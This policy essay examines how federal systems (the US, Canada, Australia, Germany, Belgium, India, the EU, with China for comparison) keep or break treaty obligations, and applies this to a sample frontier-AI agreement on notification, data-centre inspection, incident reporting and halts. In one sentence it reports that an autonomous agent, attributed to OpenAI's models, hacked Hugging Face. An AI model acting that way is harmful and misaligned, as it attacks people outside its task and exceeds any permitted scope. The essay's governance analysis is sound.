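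Congress also gave the United States exemptions that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not contain. The act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The act also limits inspections and reporting for mixtures containing low concentrations of some chemicals. The Senate consented to the convention on the condition that all samples taken in the United States stay there, so the inspectorate cannot send them to its foreign laboratories. The president's power to refuse has mattered little in practice, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, but it could encourage other countries to claim the same power. An AI inspectorate would face a limit similar to the one on samples if its inspectors could enter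 an American data centre but had to analyse every log on American computers.

The act gives states no part in approving inspections. Federal officials escort the inspectors, and federal judges issue the warrants. The act makes it a crime for any person to obstruct an authorised inspection, and it defines "person" to include a state and its local governments, so they too could be offenders. An AI statute could copy that definition, which would put a governor who blocked an inspection in the same legal position as an owner who did.

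States did affect another of the convention's obligations, the destruction of American chemical weapons. The army needed hazardous-waste permits from the states where it burned or neutralised them. Opposition in Kentucky and Colorado also helped persuade Congress to pay for alternatives to incineration. The United States missed its extended deadline of April 2012 and finished in July 2023. The states caused only part of the delay, along with accidents, technical problems and funding. States had this influence because Congress had made federal sites follow state waste rules. In an AI statute, Congress could decide in advance which state permits inspectors and their equipment would need.

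Nuclear inspections are less demanding for the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it keep nuclear weapons and does not require it to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a voluntary agreement in force since 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to inspect, usually very few. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, requires more reporting and allows some visits at short notice, but lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. Other countries could read this exclusion before the protocol took effect because it is in the text. By contrast, Congress wrote the president's power to refuse chemical inspections into domestic law after other countries had already agreed to a treaty without it.

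Federal nuclear law shows how to divide regulation with the states. Most states license hospitals and companies to use some radioactive materials, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the IAEA reporting rules to those users directly. States keep power over whether reactors are built. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new ones on economic grounds, even though only the federal government may regulate their radiation safety. The same division would suit data centres, with local governments deciding whether one is built and a federal agency controlling the international inspections.

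Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would begin with voluntary tests and work up to trial inspections of data centres. Countries would need its approval to import the most advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for most countries but a weak one for the United States, because it designs the leading chips and controls much of their export. Other countries would therefore have to rely more on American law to keep American data centres open to inspectors.

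### The sample agreement, part by part

The table assumes that Congress has passed a statute to carry out the agreement. It covers a state that opposes the agreement and one that wants to keep foreign governments informed after the federal government stops sharing information.

| Part of the agreement | What a hostile state could do | What a willing state could supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Notification | Complain | Names of large developers and signs of a site's capacity, but rarely notice of a particular run |
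| (b) Inspection | Slow it | Permits, electricity data and the findings of state inspectors or auditors |
| (c) Incident reporting | Slow it when state bodies hold the evidence | Summaries of the reports developers must send to the state |
| (d) Halt | Complain or sue | Little, unless an employee comes forward |

A hostile state could do almost nothing to obstruct notification, because the developer would write directly to a federal agency. A willing state could identify large developers by requiring them to register, as New York does, and could publish records of a site's power supply. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, a 100-megawatt site could power roughly 100,000 H100s, which at the earlier speed could reach 10^26 operations in about a month. If such a site had been running for a year and the federal government had reported no large training run, other governments would have a reason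 to ask what it was doing. The developer might have a good explanation, since companies use most of the same chips to run finished models for customers.

A hostile state could delay inspections in several ways. Its agencies could withhold building plans, local police could leave crowd control to federal marshals, and a city inspector could demand a permit before anyone installed cameras or power sensors. Congress could exempt the equipment from local permits. A state could probably stop inspections altogether only if the president had made the agreement alone, because a law like the visitor ban would then probably stand.

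A willing state would find it hard to replace the foreign inspectors. It would need a law of its own to let them into a private data centre against the owner's wishes, and a court might strike that law down for interfering with foreign policy. It could send its own inspectors under its safety laws and publish their findings. From 2028, Illinois's audit summaries would add to the published information. Foreign governments would get less detail than from their own visits, and they would have to trust the state's inspector or auditor.

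Incident reports are the evidence a willing state could most easily provide. From 2027, SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it receives. A foreign government could learn from the summary that serious incidents had happened, but perhaps not which models were involved. The summary would also come far too late for the 72-hour deadline, though California could change its law to share the information sooner. A hostile state could delay a report if its hospitals or police held the evidence, but the developer would still have to tell Washington what it knew. Victims may also disclose an incident first, as the AI company Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it announced that an autonomous agent had hacked it. OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible.

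A federal agency would send an order to halt to the developer, so a state that opposed the order could do little except protest or support the developer in court. The state could refuse to cut off the developer's electricity, but that would not matter much because the developer would already face federal penalties. If California adopted the shutdown power its officials proposed in November, it could order a halt itself when the federal government would not.

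Checking that a training run had stopped would be harder than ordering it to stop. The developer could switch the same chips to customers' work, and the site's electricity use might barely change. Power data alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, so even hourly readings published by a state could not show whether the developer had obeyed. An engineer who knew the run had continued would be a better source. If SB 53's whistleblower protections covered that engineer, they could already take a warning of catastrophic danger to California's attorney general.

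## Do other federations keep their treaties?

After *Medellín*, the United States still owed Mexico a review that Texas refused to give. Other federations have faced the same problem. Australia's parliament can override a state that obstructs a treaty, and has done so. Canada and Germany usually get their provinces' or states' agreement before taking on a treaty obligation. Neither method works every time. Unitary countries also break promises when local officials or companies ignore the national government, so a treaty partner learns less than it might seem from knowing that a country is a federation.

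### Canada: the provinces' share of the power

Canada's founders expected Britain to go on making the country's treaties. Section 132 of the 1867 constitution let the national parliament carry out treaties between the British Empire and foreign countries, even on provincial subjects. It did not mention treaties that Canada might make in its own name, as it was doing by the 1930s.

In 1935 Canada ratified three international conventions on working conditions, and Parliament passed laws on weekly rest, minimum wages and hours of work to carry them out. Provinces objected that working conditions were theirs to regulate. The six Supreme Court of Canada judges who heard the case split evenly, and it went to the Privy Council, a committee of judges in London that was then Canada's final court of appeal. On 28 January 1937 the Privy Council struck the laws down in *The Attorney General of Canada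 v The Attorney General of Ontario*, usually known as *Labour Conventions*. Lord Atkin wrote that the national government "cannot, merely by making promises to foreign countries, clothe itself with legislative authority". He reasoned that Canada could still carry out any treaty if the national and provincial legislatures cooperated, because together they had every necessary power.

The court could have ruled the other way, since five years earlier it had let Parliament regulate radio to carry out a 1927 convention. Strom and Finkle (1993), in *Treaty Implementation*, urged Canada's Supreme Court to return to that earlier ruling. It has never done so, and in practice the national government needs the provinces' cooperation before it promises anything within their jurisdiction.

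Strom and Finkle, who both worked for the Canadian government, thought the rule weakened Canada in negotiations. When Canada negotiated free trade with the United States in the 1980s, about 76% of its exports went there, while only 14% of American exports went to Canada. Canada was the weaker party and also had to bargain with its own provinces. Nobody knew in advance which parts of the deal would fall to the provinces, so they could demand a say in nearly everything, and American negotiators knew it. But Strom and Finkle could not show what Canada had lost as a result, because Canadian officials rarely discuss what they failed to get. Other scholars point out that Canada has joined many major treaties. The expected dispute over the trade deal also did not happen. Parliament passed a law to carry out the deal in 1988, and five years later no province had gone to court.

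Foreign governments can adapt to the Canadian rule. When the European Union opened trade talks with Canada in 2009, it insisted that the provinces take part, because it wanted European companies to compete for provincial government contracts. The provinces sent negotiators. A partner that does this negotiates somewhat more slowly, but it hears directly from the governments that will have to carry out the agreement.

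Canada might be able to carry out an agreement on frontier AI without its provinces. The federal parliament can legislate on criminal law, trade affecting the whole country and matters of national concern. In 2021 the Supreme Court relied on the national concern power when it upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions, by 6 votes to 3. A duty to report very large training runs might pass the same test. A treaty that set rules for AI in hospitals and schools would be much harder to carry out, since the provinces run both.

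### Australia: a power that governments hesitate to use

Australia's constitution gives its national parliament power over "external affairs". In 1936 the High Court, the country's highest court, agreed that this let Parliament regulate flights within a single state to carry out an air navigation treaty. But most of the judges struck down the regulations at issue because they strayed too far from the treaty's text.

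Australia's decisive test began in 1978, when Tasmania's state-owned electricity company proposed a dam that would have flooded a large stretch of the Franklin River. Australia nominated the area for the World Heritage list in 1981, and an international committee listed it the next year. Environmental Law Australia's *Tasmanian Dam Case* explains that the listing could not stop the dam without a national law. Malcolm Fraser's government refused to pass one. Bob Hawke's Labor Party promised to intervene, won the 1983 election and passed the law, but Tasmania kept building. On 1 July 1983 the High Court ruled 4 to 3 for the national government, and the project ended.

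The four judges disagreed about how far the power reached. Justice William Deane, whose vote decided the case, required a law to be reasonably "appropriate and adapted" to the treaty's purpose, but did not require the subject to be a national one. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs, who dissented, had warned in a case the year before that a government could sign treaties until the division of powers was "completely obliterated". The court nonetheless settled on the wide view in later cases, and Australia's main environmental law now depends on it.

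Two details of the ruling matter for AI. Once the High Court had found that Parliament could control the subject, the World Heritage Convention's federal clause did not excuse Australia from any of its obligations. The Australian Constitution Centre's *Tasmanian Dams Case* (2023) also notes that the electricity company counted as a trading corporation, which Parliament may regulate without any treaty. Nearly every frontier AI developer would count as a trading corporation too.

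Fraser's refusal is a warning to treaty partners. The convention bound Australia equally before and after the 1983 election. As the later ruling showed, his government already had the power to act, but it didn't want a fight with Tasmania.

Parliament overrode Tasmania again in the 1990s. The state's criminal code still punished sex between men, even in private, with up to 21 years in prison, although the last prosecution had been in 1984. On 25 December 1991, the first day Australians could do so, an activist named Nicholas Toonen complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to the committee's *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the national government passed on Tasmania's arguments about public health and morals, but rejected them and conceded that the state had violated Toonen's privacy. The committee found a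 breach on 31 March 1994 and called for the repeal of the offences.

Parliament responded the same year with a law protecting private sexual conduct between consenting adults throughout the country. According to Remedy Australia, which tracks how the country responds to such decisions, the committee was satisfied once Tasmania had changed its code, which it did in 1997. The national government used an international ruling to do something it already wanted to do, so the case is weaker evidence of what Australia would do if the national government sympathised with the state.

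### Inspectors at the prison gate

Australia has a worse record on inspections, its closest equivalent to part (b) of the sample agreement. In 2017 it ratified an optional protocol to the UN Convention against Torture that lets a UN subcommittee visit places where people are detained. State governments run most of the country's prisons.

In October 2022, a delegation from the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspended its tour of Australia after New South Wales and Queensland kept it out of some or all of their detention facilities. The delegation's head called this "a clear breach by Australia" (JURIST, *UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspends review of Australia prisons*, 2022). The national attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, said he was disappointed in New South Wales. In February 2023 the subcommittee cancelled the rest of the visit. ABC 17 News reported its chair as saying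 that the federal authorities had cooperated well but two states still refused full access. The Australian Human Rights Commission blamed the country's fragmented approach to protecting detainees.

Little had changed by November 2026, when Queensland and the Northern Territory each refused a UN expert entry to a child prison, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *UN Expert Denied Entry to Queensland and NT Child Prisons* (2026) reports. The territory's refusal is telling because a territory has none of a state's constitutional protection. The national parliament cancelled the Northern Territory's law on assisted dying in 1997, and the division of powers would not stop it from letting UN experts into the territory's prisons if it wanted to.

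The law is less certain for the states. The dam ruling suggests that Parliament could order them to admit inspectors, but Australian courts also protect a state's ability to function as a government, and Parliament has never tested this power. Even if the order were valid, prison staff who answer to the state would have to carry it out. Larger states also wanted the national government to pay for the permanent monitoring bodies that the protocol requires.

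A data centre is easier to open to inspectors than a state prison, because it usually belongs to a private company. The danger to an AI agreement is therefore smaller than the prison cases suggest, except where states own the computers, as they sometimes do through state universities.

### Germany and Belgium: asking before signing

In 1933 Germany signed a treaty with the Vatican that protected Catholic schools. In 1954 Lower Saxony passed a school law that the federal government thought violated the treaty. In March 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the treaty still bound Germany, but that the federal government could not make Lower Saxony comply because the states (Länder) were responsible for schools.

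That November, the federal government and the Länder reached the Lindau Agreement. The federal government may negotiate treaties on subjects that belong to the Länder alone, but it must involve them early and obtain their consent before Germany is bound. A standing commission of Land officials examines the drafts. Each side kept its own view of what the constitution requires, so the arrangement rests more on habit and mutual convenience than on law. Treaty partners get a firmer promise than the Vatican did, but one unwilling Land can delay it.

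The Länder also carry out most federal laws, including those on subjects the national parliament controls. *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021) collected 40 AI policy documents from Land governments, with at least one from each of the 16 Länder. Some covered AI in a few lines, while others set out full strategies, usually built around local industries. Most of the documents promote AI instead of restricting it, so they are not evidence that the Länder would resist an international agreement, but they show that 16 administrations already have their own plans. If an inspection law left enforcement to the Länder, they might inspect in 16 different ways, which a single federal agency would avoid.

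Under Belgium's constitution, the regions make treaties on their own subjects, and the country cannot join a treaty that covers both national and regional subjects until they agree. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of about 3.6 million people, voted against letting Belgium sign the trade agreement between the European Union and Canada. Every EU country had to sign, so the vote blocked the agreement for all 28. Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks a week later and said the Union seemed unable to conclude a treaty.

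Belgium's governments settled on 27 October, and Canada and the Union signed three days later. Wallonia had won three main things:

- Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments were compatible with EU law;
- farmers would get stronger assurances of protection against a surge of imports;
- regional parliaments would keep their say over whether Belgium finally ratified.

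The treaty's text did not change. The court approved the tribunals in April 2019, and most of the agreement had been in provisional use since September 2017.

Wallonia had objected for months before the vote, so the delay, which was short, came more from a failure to deal with a known problem than from a surprise. But the timing made the objection far more powerful than it would have been at the start, when negotiators could have changed the text. In an AI agreement, a region that hosted an important chip factory or data centre would have the same reason to wait until the last week.

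### India: legal power without political control

Article 253 of India's constitution gives the national parliament about the clearest override power in any large federation. Parliament may make any law needed to carry out a treaty or a decision taken at an international conference, even on subjects that belong to the states. When it passed a national environmental protection law in 1986, it relied on the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, whose declaration was not a treaty. On the same reasoning, a detailed declaration at an AI summit might be enough for Parliament to regulate developers in every state, whereas in the United States a political commitment gives Congress no new power.

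Article 253 helps only after the national government has decided to act. In September 2011 India was about to sign an agreement with Bangladesh on sharing the water of the Teesta, a river that runs through West Bengal. The state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, objected and pulled out of the trip to Dhaka for the signing. Parliament could have used Article 253 to impose the agreement on West Bengal, but the national coalition depended partly on Banerjee's party. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh went to Dhaka and left without signing the agreement.

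Article 253 lets India's Parliament pass a uniform law to implement a treaty, but that law may rely on state officials to carry it out. State pollution boards, for example, administer much of India's environmental law, and they vary greatly in staff and funding, so inspections may not be uniform.

### The European Union and the AI convention

The European Union divides powers much as a federation does, though it is not one. Some subjects belong to the Union and others to its member countries. An agreement that covers both, called a mixed agreement, usually needs approval from the Union and from every member under its own constitution. This gave the Belgian region of Wallonia a say over the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

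The European Union could ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention without waiting for 27 national parliaments. The European Commission negotiated for the Union and argued that the Union alone had the power to join, because its AI Act already covered most of the same subjects. The Union can also enforce its rules for frontier models itself, since the Commission's AI Office directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

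The Union's ratification does not count towards the three that the convention needs from Council of Europe members. If EU countries leave ratification to the Union, all three will have to come from members outside it, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

### Do unitary countries do better?

A unitary government has the legal authority to command its local officials, but it may not be able to use that authority effectively. In China, Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism*, Beijing has always had the power to regulate local governments but has lacked "the capacity, not the authority" to do it well.

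Part of the difficulty comes from how the Communist Party judges officials. Superiors look at whether a local official met a target, and much less at how. This rewards officials for finding their own methods and gives them a reason to hide the awkward ones. In AI policy, Wu contrasts Shenzhen, which has pushed companies to bring products to market quickly and accepted looser supervision, with the city of Beijing, which has prioritized public services and social stability. Local courts have also made decisions on copyright in AI-generated work that are hard to reconcile. A Shenzhen court gave the rights to the company behind the software, while a Beijing court gave them to the person who used it.

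Data centres are the case closest to the sample agreement. Wu reports that local governments own many of China's data centres, that state telecoms companies and large technology firms run most of the rest, and that each data centre usually follows the rules of a single province. Some local governments built more capacity than was needed, which suggests that the central government did not closely control what they were building. If foreign inspectors asked for a complete list of data centres, the ministry responsible might not have one.

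Wu's examples concern domestic policy, and Beijing can suspend a local experiment whenever it chooses. A treaty that the top leadership cared about would probably get more obedience than an industrial plan. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is a better test, and China first failed and then recovered. The treaty required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising again for several years. The next year, measurements from South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The government promised a crackdown, and emissions soon fell.

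The factories had broken national law, so the authorities had the legal power to stop them throughout. They had lacked either information or effort, and foreign measurements gave them a reason to investigate and enforce the law. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, so an AI agreement would need another way to find violations that a province had missed.

Trade negotiators foresaw trouble with China's local governments, so when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its terms of entry required it to apply its trade rules uniformly, including local ones, and to set up a way for companies to report local violations to the national authorities. Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask the same of any country, whatever its constitution.

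### What the numbers can and cannot show

Visits by the UN's torture inspectors allow a small comparison between federations and unitary countries. By early 2023, the inspectors had made more than 80 visits to over 60 countries and had ended only two early, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*. One was to Australia, a federation, and the other to Rwanda, a unitary country. The inspectors had also suspended visits to Azerbaijan in 2014 and Ukraine in 2016, both unitary, after officials blocked them.

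Three of the four countries that obstructed the inspectors were unitary, but four cases are too few to show a pattern, and only about 25 countries in the world are federations. How each case ended is more informative. The inspectors returned to Azerbaijan and Ukraine within months, after the national governments gave way. In Australia, the visit failed even though the national government was already cooperating.

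Ratification of labour treaties is another rough measure. The United States has ratified only 14 of the International Labour Organization's roughly 190 conventions, while Canada has ratified fewer than 50 and Belgium more than 100. All three are federations, so federalism alone cannot explain the gap.

Counts of broken treaties can also mislead because they leave out the treaties a country never joined. Cheffins, a Canadian law professor writing decades before the dam case, observed that Canada and Australia were usually very cautious about joining agreements they might lack the power to carry out. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries are each offered 100 treaties. A cautious federation joins 50 and keeps 48, while a bolder unitary country joins 90 and keeps 81. The federation has the better record, at 96% against 90%, but its partners get 33 fewer kept treaties.

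A fair study would therefore have to follow every country from the moment a treaty opened, record when each one joined, and measure what happened in practice. It would also have to separate the effects of federalism from those of size and wealth, which is hard when the federations include Switzerland, Nigeria and the United States. The cases above show how promises fail more clearly than how often, and the evidence does not support a claim that federations are generally less reliable.

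### When a state refuses

The cases suggest that a federal government's power to override its states works best against companies. Australia's federal government could stop a dam by forbidding a corporation to build it, but could not get inspectors into a prison staffed by state employees. Most of the duties in the sample agreement fall on companies.

Early consultation helps more where states have to perform the duty themselves, such as passing on hospital records after an AI accident. Consultation is most useful while negotiators can still change the text. The Länder see a German draft at that stage, whereas Wallonia used its strongest power, refusing consent, after the text was finished. A state's consent may also not survive a change of government, because the new government may not feel bound by a promise its opponents made.

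Austria combines the two. Its constitution requires the states to carry out treaties on the subjects they control. If a state fails to act in time, the national government gains the power to make the necessary law until the state does its part. States keep their role as long as they use it, and a foreign partner knows that some government will be able to act. The arrangement resembles the American strip-mining programme, in which federal regulators can step in when a state fails to act.

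A national government can help states comply with a treaty by paying for the work, which might have won over some of the Australian states that balked at the cost of monitoring prisons. It can also make the state that causes a breach bear the cost. Since 2006 Germany's constitution has divided the cost of breaking international obligations between the federal government and the Länder according to who was responsible. This matters most when a breach costs money, as it can in the European Union, whose Court of Justice can fine member countries.

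The first such fine fell on a unitary country, Greece, which had failed to close an illegal waste dump at Kouroupitos in Crete, partly because local people opposed the alternatives. In July 2000 the court ordered it to pay €20,000 for every day the breach continued. Greece closed the dump the following year, after paying about €5.4 million. Fines of that size would do little to deter a state that earned far more from the data centres it was protecting, so an AI agreement that relied on fines would have to set them much higher.

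## What did US states' climate pledges achieve when Washington withdrew?

When Washington left the Paris Agreement on climate change, about half the states promised to keep working towards its goals. They kept many policies and passed some new ones, but they did not make up for the loss of federal action. US emissions in 2025 were close to what analysts had forecast in 2018 assuming no further measures. In AI, a few states could achieve more on their own than on climate, but Washington could also stop them more easily.

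### Two exits from Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress. The agreement is a treaty, but it does not legally require countries to meet their targets. President Obama's target was to cut US emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025.

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The same day, the governors of California, New York and Washington State formed the US Climate Alliance, whose members promised to pursue the Obama administration's emissions target within their own borders and report their progress. Within a week, more than 1,200 governors, mayors, companies and universities had signed a declaration called We Are Still In. Only countries and bodies like the European Union can join the agreement, so these were political commitments, and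 no treaty partner was entitled to complain if a state broke them.

The Paris Agreement did not let any country give notice of withdrawal until November 2019, and notice takes a year to have effect. The United States therefore did not formally leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won, and it rejoined on 19 February 2021. It was outside the agreement for only 107 days, but the federal government had made little effort to meet its target for most of the three years before the exit.

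Trump began a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new vote.

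The Alliance responded to the second withdrawal much as it had to the first. It wrote to the UN's climate chief that its members would continue, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation again offered to help cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget.

### How much of the country signed up

The Alliance had 24 governors in early 2025, including a few from territories. Their jurisdictions held about 55% of the US population and 60% of the economy, but produced only about 40% of US carbon dioxide emissions from energy use. Texas, which emits about twice as much as California, never joined. Neither did Indiana or West Virginia, which burn a lot of coal for their size.

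That gap limits how much the members could contribute to a national target. Suppose they produced 40% of national emissions in 2005 and emissions in other states stayed flat. Members would have to cut their own emissions by 65% to cut the national total by 26%. If they cut only the 26% they had promised, the national total would fall by about 10%.

We Are Still In covered more of the country because it included cities and companies in states that had not joined. By 2019 its supporters and similar groups represented about two thirds of the US population and just over half of US emissions. But a city usually cannot close a power station or set rules for cars, so counting all the emissions within its borders overstates how much its pledge could reduce them.

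Members can also leave. Montana joined in 2019 and withdrew in 2021, after its voters elected a new governor.

### What the forecasts promised

America's Pledge, a project that Bloomberg and California Governor Jerry Brown started in 2017, was the main attempt to estimate what states and cities could do without Washington. Researchers listed the policies and promises of states, cities and companies and removed overlaps, such as a city's promise to buy clean power that state law already required. For their 2018 report, they then used a model of the energy system to estimate 2025 emissions under three scenarios, each compared with 2005 levels.

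| Scenario | What it assumed | Forecast cut by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current measures | Existing policies and market trends continue | 17% |
| Ten extra strategies | States, cities and companies also act on coal plants, methane leaks, electric cars and similar targets | 21% |
| Wider engagement | Many more of them take part, with stronger policies | 24% |

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that US emissions in 2025 were about 18% below their 2005 level, after rising by 2.4% that year. The two studies counted emissions slightly differently, but the result is much nearer to the first scenario than to the others. It also reflects some federal help that the 2018 report could not have accounted for, chiefly the clean-energy subsidies Congress passed in 2022.

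The forecast of 17% already included policies states had adopted by 2018, so the Alliance's members had some part in the outcome. But the additional effort the coalitions asked for in response to the withdrawal either fell short of what they hoped for or was offset by federal rollbacks and economic growth.

In a peer-reviewed 2020 study, Nathan Hultman of the University of Maryland and colleagues extended the analysis to 2030. They estimated that existing policies would cut emissions by 25%, and that the cut would reach 37% if states, cities and companies expanded their efforts and 49% if the federal government also joined in. These are estimates of what determined governments could do, not forecasts. The 37% figure assumes that many state legislatures would pass laws their voters had not yet demanded.

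Later forecasts show how much Washington's choices matter. In 2024 Rhodium expected US emissions in 2035 to be 38–56% below their 2005 level. In 2025, after the change of president and Congress's repeal of many clean-energy subsidies, it expected them to be only 26–35% below. Both forecasts included the states' existing policies, so those policies did not prevent the expected reduction from shrinking.

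### Which cuts would have happened anyway

The Alliance reported that its members' net emissions in 2022 were 19% below their 2005 level. The Environmental Protection Agency put the national decline at 17%. If members produced 40% of emissions in 2005, emissions in the rest of the country fell by about 16%. Had members' emissions fallen at the same rate as the rest of the country's, the national decline would have been only about 1.3 percentage points smaller.

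That figure is a crude measure of what state policy achieved. It may be too high, because several Alliance states have slow-growing populations and little heavy industry, so their emissions might have fallen faster anyway. It may also be too low, because state policies can cut emissions elsewhere. California's car rules, for example, led manufacturers to develop cleaner models that they sold across the country.

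Most of the national decline in emissions since 2005 came from electricity, where cheap natural gas, and later wind and solar power, replaced coal. This also happened in states that made no climate pledges. Texas, for example, produces more wind power than any other state, largely because it is windy and state regulators ordered new power lines, funded through customers' electricity bills, to the windiest areas.

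Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory linked roughly half the growth in American renewable electricity since 2000 to state laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power, though the share has been smaller in recent years. Most of those laws were older than the Alliance, so they are evidence that state policy works, but not that the 2017 pledges did.

The clearest new effort was legislation. California in 2018 and New York, Washington State and New Mexico in 2019 passed laws requiring carbon-free electricity by 2040 or 2045. Such distant deadlines would have had little effect on emissions by 2025. New York has also missed some nearer deadlines. Its 2019 law required regulations to enforce the state's emission limits by January 2024, and in October 2025 a state judge ruled that officials had broken the law by not issuing them.

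The states helped bring Washington back in one field, the regulation of hydrofluorocarbons. These gases, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, warm the climate far more per tonne than carbon dioxide. After a federal court struck down part of a federal rule against them in 2017, California and several other Alliance states passed their own restrictions. Manufacturers, which already had substitutes to sell, did not want a different rule in every state. In December 2020 Congress passed a law phasing the gases down, and Trump signed it. Less than two years later, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, the treaty that phases them down worldwide. The state rules were not the only cause, because manufacturers also wanted access to export markets.

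### What a state may sign with a foreign government

The Constitution forbids states to make a "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". Its Compact Clause also requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Read literally, the clause would cover almost everything a governor signs abroad.

The Supreme Court has not read it literally. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a state boundary, it held that states need consent only for agreements that increase their political power in a way that might interfere with federal supremacy. In 1978 the Court applied that test to a commission that several states had set up to coordinate their taxes. Congress had not approved it, but the arrangement was valid because the states gained no new powers, gave none away and could leave whenever they liked. In 1985 the Court listed some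 usual signs of a compact:

- the states set up a joint body to regulate the subject;
- one state's law takes effect only if the other acts;
- neither state can change or repeal its law on its own.

These cases concerned agreements between US states. Lawyers, including those at the State Department, generally assume that the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments, since one clause covers both. The Supreme Court has never confirmed this. An 1840 case gives some support to the opposite view: four justices thought that even an informal understanding to hand over a murder suspect to Canada needed the consent of Congress.

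States almost never ask Congress to approve their agreements with foreign governments. Congress has voted on only about a dozen since 1870, all of them about bridges, roads, firefighting or emergencies. The federal government keeps no register of the rest. The legal scholar Ryan Scoville used public records requests to collect more than 600 that were in force, and his collection is incomplete. China and its provinces and cities were the most common partners, followed by Canada and its provinces. About a quarter of the agreements used binding words such as "shall".

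The federal government has mostly tolerated this. In 2001 a North Dakota senator complained about an understanding in which Missouri and the Canadian province of Manitoba agreed to oppose water transfers that would have benefited his state. The State Department replied that the Constitution did not give the executive branch specific responsibility for enforcing the clause. The department has also offered to help states word their agreements so that they are not binding.

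### The carbon market California shares with Québec

Washington did sue over the most ambitious of these agreements, between California and Québec. Each government limits the total emissions of its large polluters and issues permits, called allowances, up to that limit. A company must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to companies that can't. In 2013 the two governments agreed to link their systems from 2014. They now hold joint auctions, and a California refinery can meet its obligation with an allowance issued in Québec.

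In October 2019 the Trump administration sued, arguing that the agreement was either a treaty, which states cannot make, or a compact that Congress had not approved. The text gave this argument some support. It has chapters and articles, often says that the parties "shall" do things, and requires unanimous consent and a 12-month wait to end the agreement.

In March 2020 a federal judge in California, William Shubb, ruled for the state. He held that the agreement was not a treaty because it did not create a military alliance or a general trade pact, or surrender sovereignty. He also held that it was not a compact that needed the consent of Congress, because each system could operate without the other and the non-profit company that ran the joint auctions had no power over either government. He gave most weight to California's ability to change or repeal its own regulations at any time, which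 would end its participation whatever the agreement said about notice.

In July he also rejected the argument that the agreement interfered with foreign policy. The administration had said that leaving Paris would let it negotiate a better deal, but he found that an intention to negotiate eventually was not a clear policy that could displace state law. The administration appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case, so no higher court has ruled on the agreement. Another judge could give more weight to its mandatory wording.

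Under Shubb's reasoning, the link was lawful largely because California remained free to leave it, which gives foreign partners only a weak promise. A state that tried to make its promise firmer would be more likely to need the consent of Congress. The notice provisions had already failed to prevent an abrupt exit by Ontario, which joined the market in January 2018, elected a new government in June and cancelled its programme within weeks. California and Québec had to block transfers from Ontario accounts to protect their own market.

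California and Québec keep their carbon markets linked mostly out of self-interest. Companies on both sides own allowances that would lose value if the link broke, and each government earns money from the auctions. Both also require large emitters to have their reports checked, so neither has to take the other's word for how much its companies emitted. California is now trying to enlarge the market, and in September 2026 Governor Newsom announced a step towards linking it with Washington State's (Governor of California, *During Climate Week NYC, Governor Newsom announces major development*, 2026). By the state's count, California's programme covers about 80% of its emissions and has paid for $37 billion of climate projects over 13 years.

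### Washington's campaign against state climate laws

The second Trump administration has gone further than the first. In April 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to act against state climate laws. The department then sued New York and Vermont over "climate superfund" laws, which charge fossil fuel producers for past emissions. New York wanted $75 billion, to be charged to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2000 and 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2026). In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress cancelling the federal permission that let California set stricter standards for cars and trucks, which about a dozen other states had copied. California sued.

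New York has lost twice in the trial courts over its Climate Change Superfund Act. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for West Virginia and the US Chamber of Commerce in cases they had brought, holding that federal air pollution law displaced the act. As the law firm Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted* explains, the federal law does not cover emissions abroad, so she considered foreign producers separately and found that charging them would intrude on federal control of foreign affairs. On 23 September, a second federal court ruled against the state on both grounds in the Justice Department's case, and New York appealed a month later, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*.

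New York argued that the US had weakened the Justice Department's case by leaving the UN climate convention, since Washington no longer had an international climate policy for a state law to disrupt. The administration replied that leaving was itself a policy, and that state laws of this kind undermined it, as E&E News' *DOJ* reported. If appeal courts accept this argument, a president could weaken state laws on a subject by leaving the treaty that deals with it.

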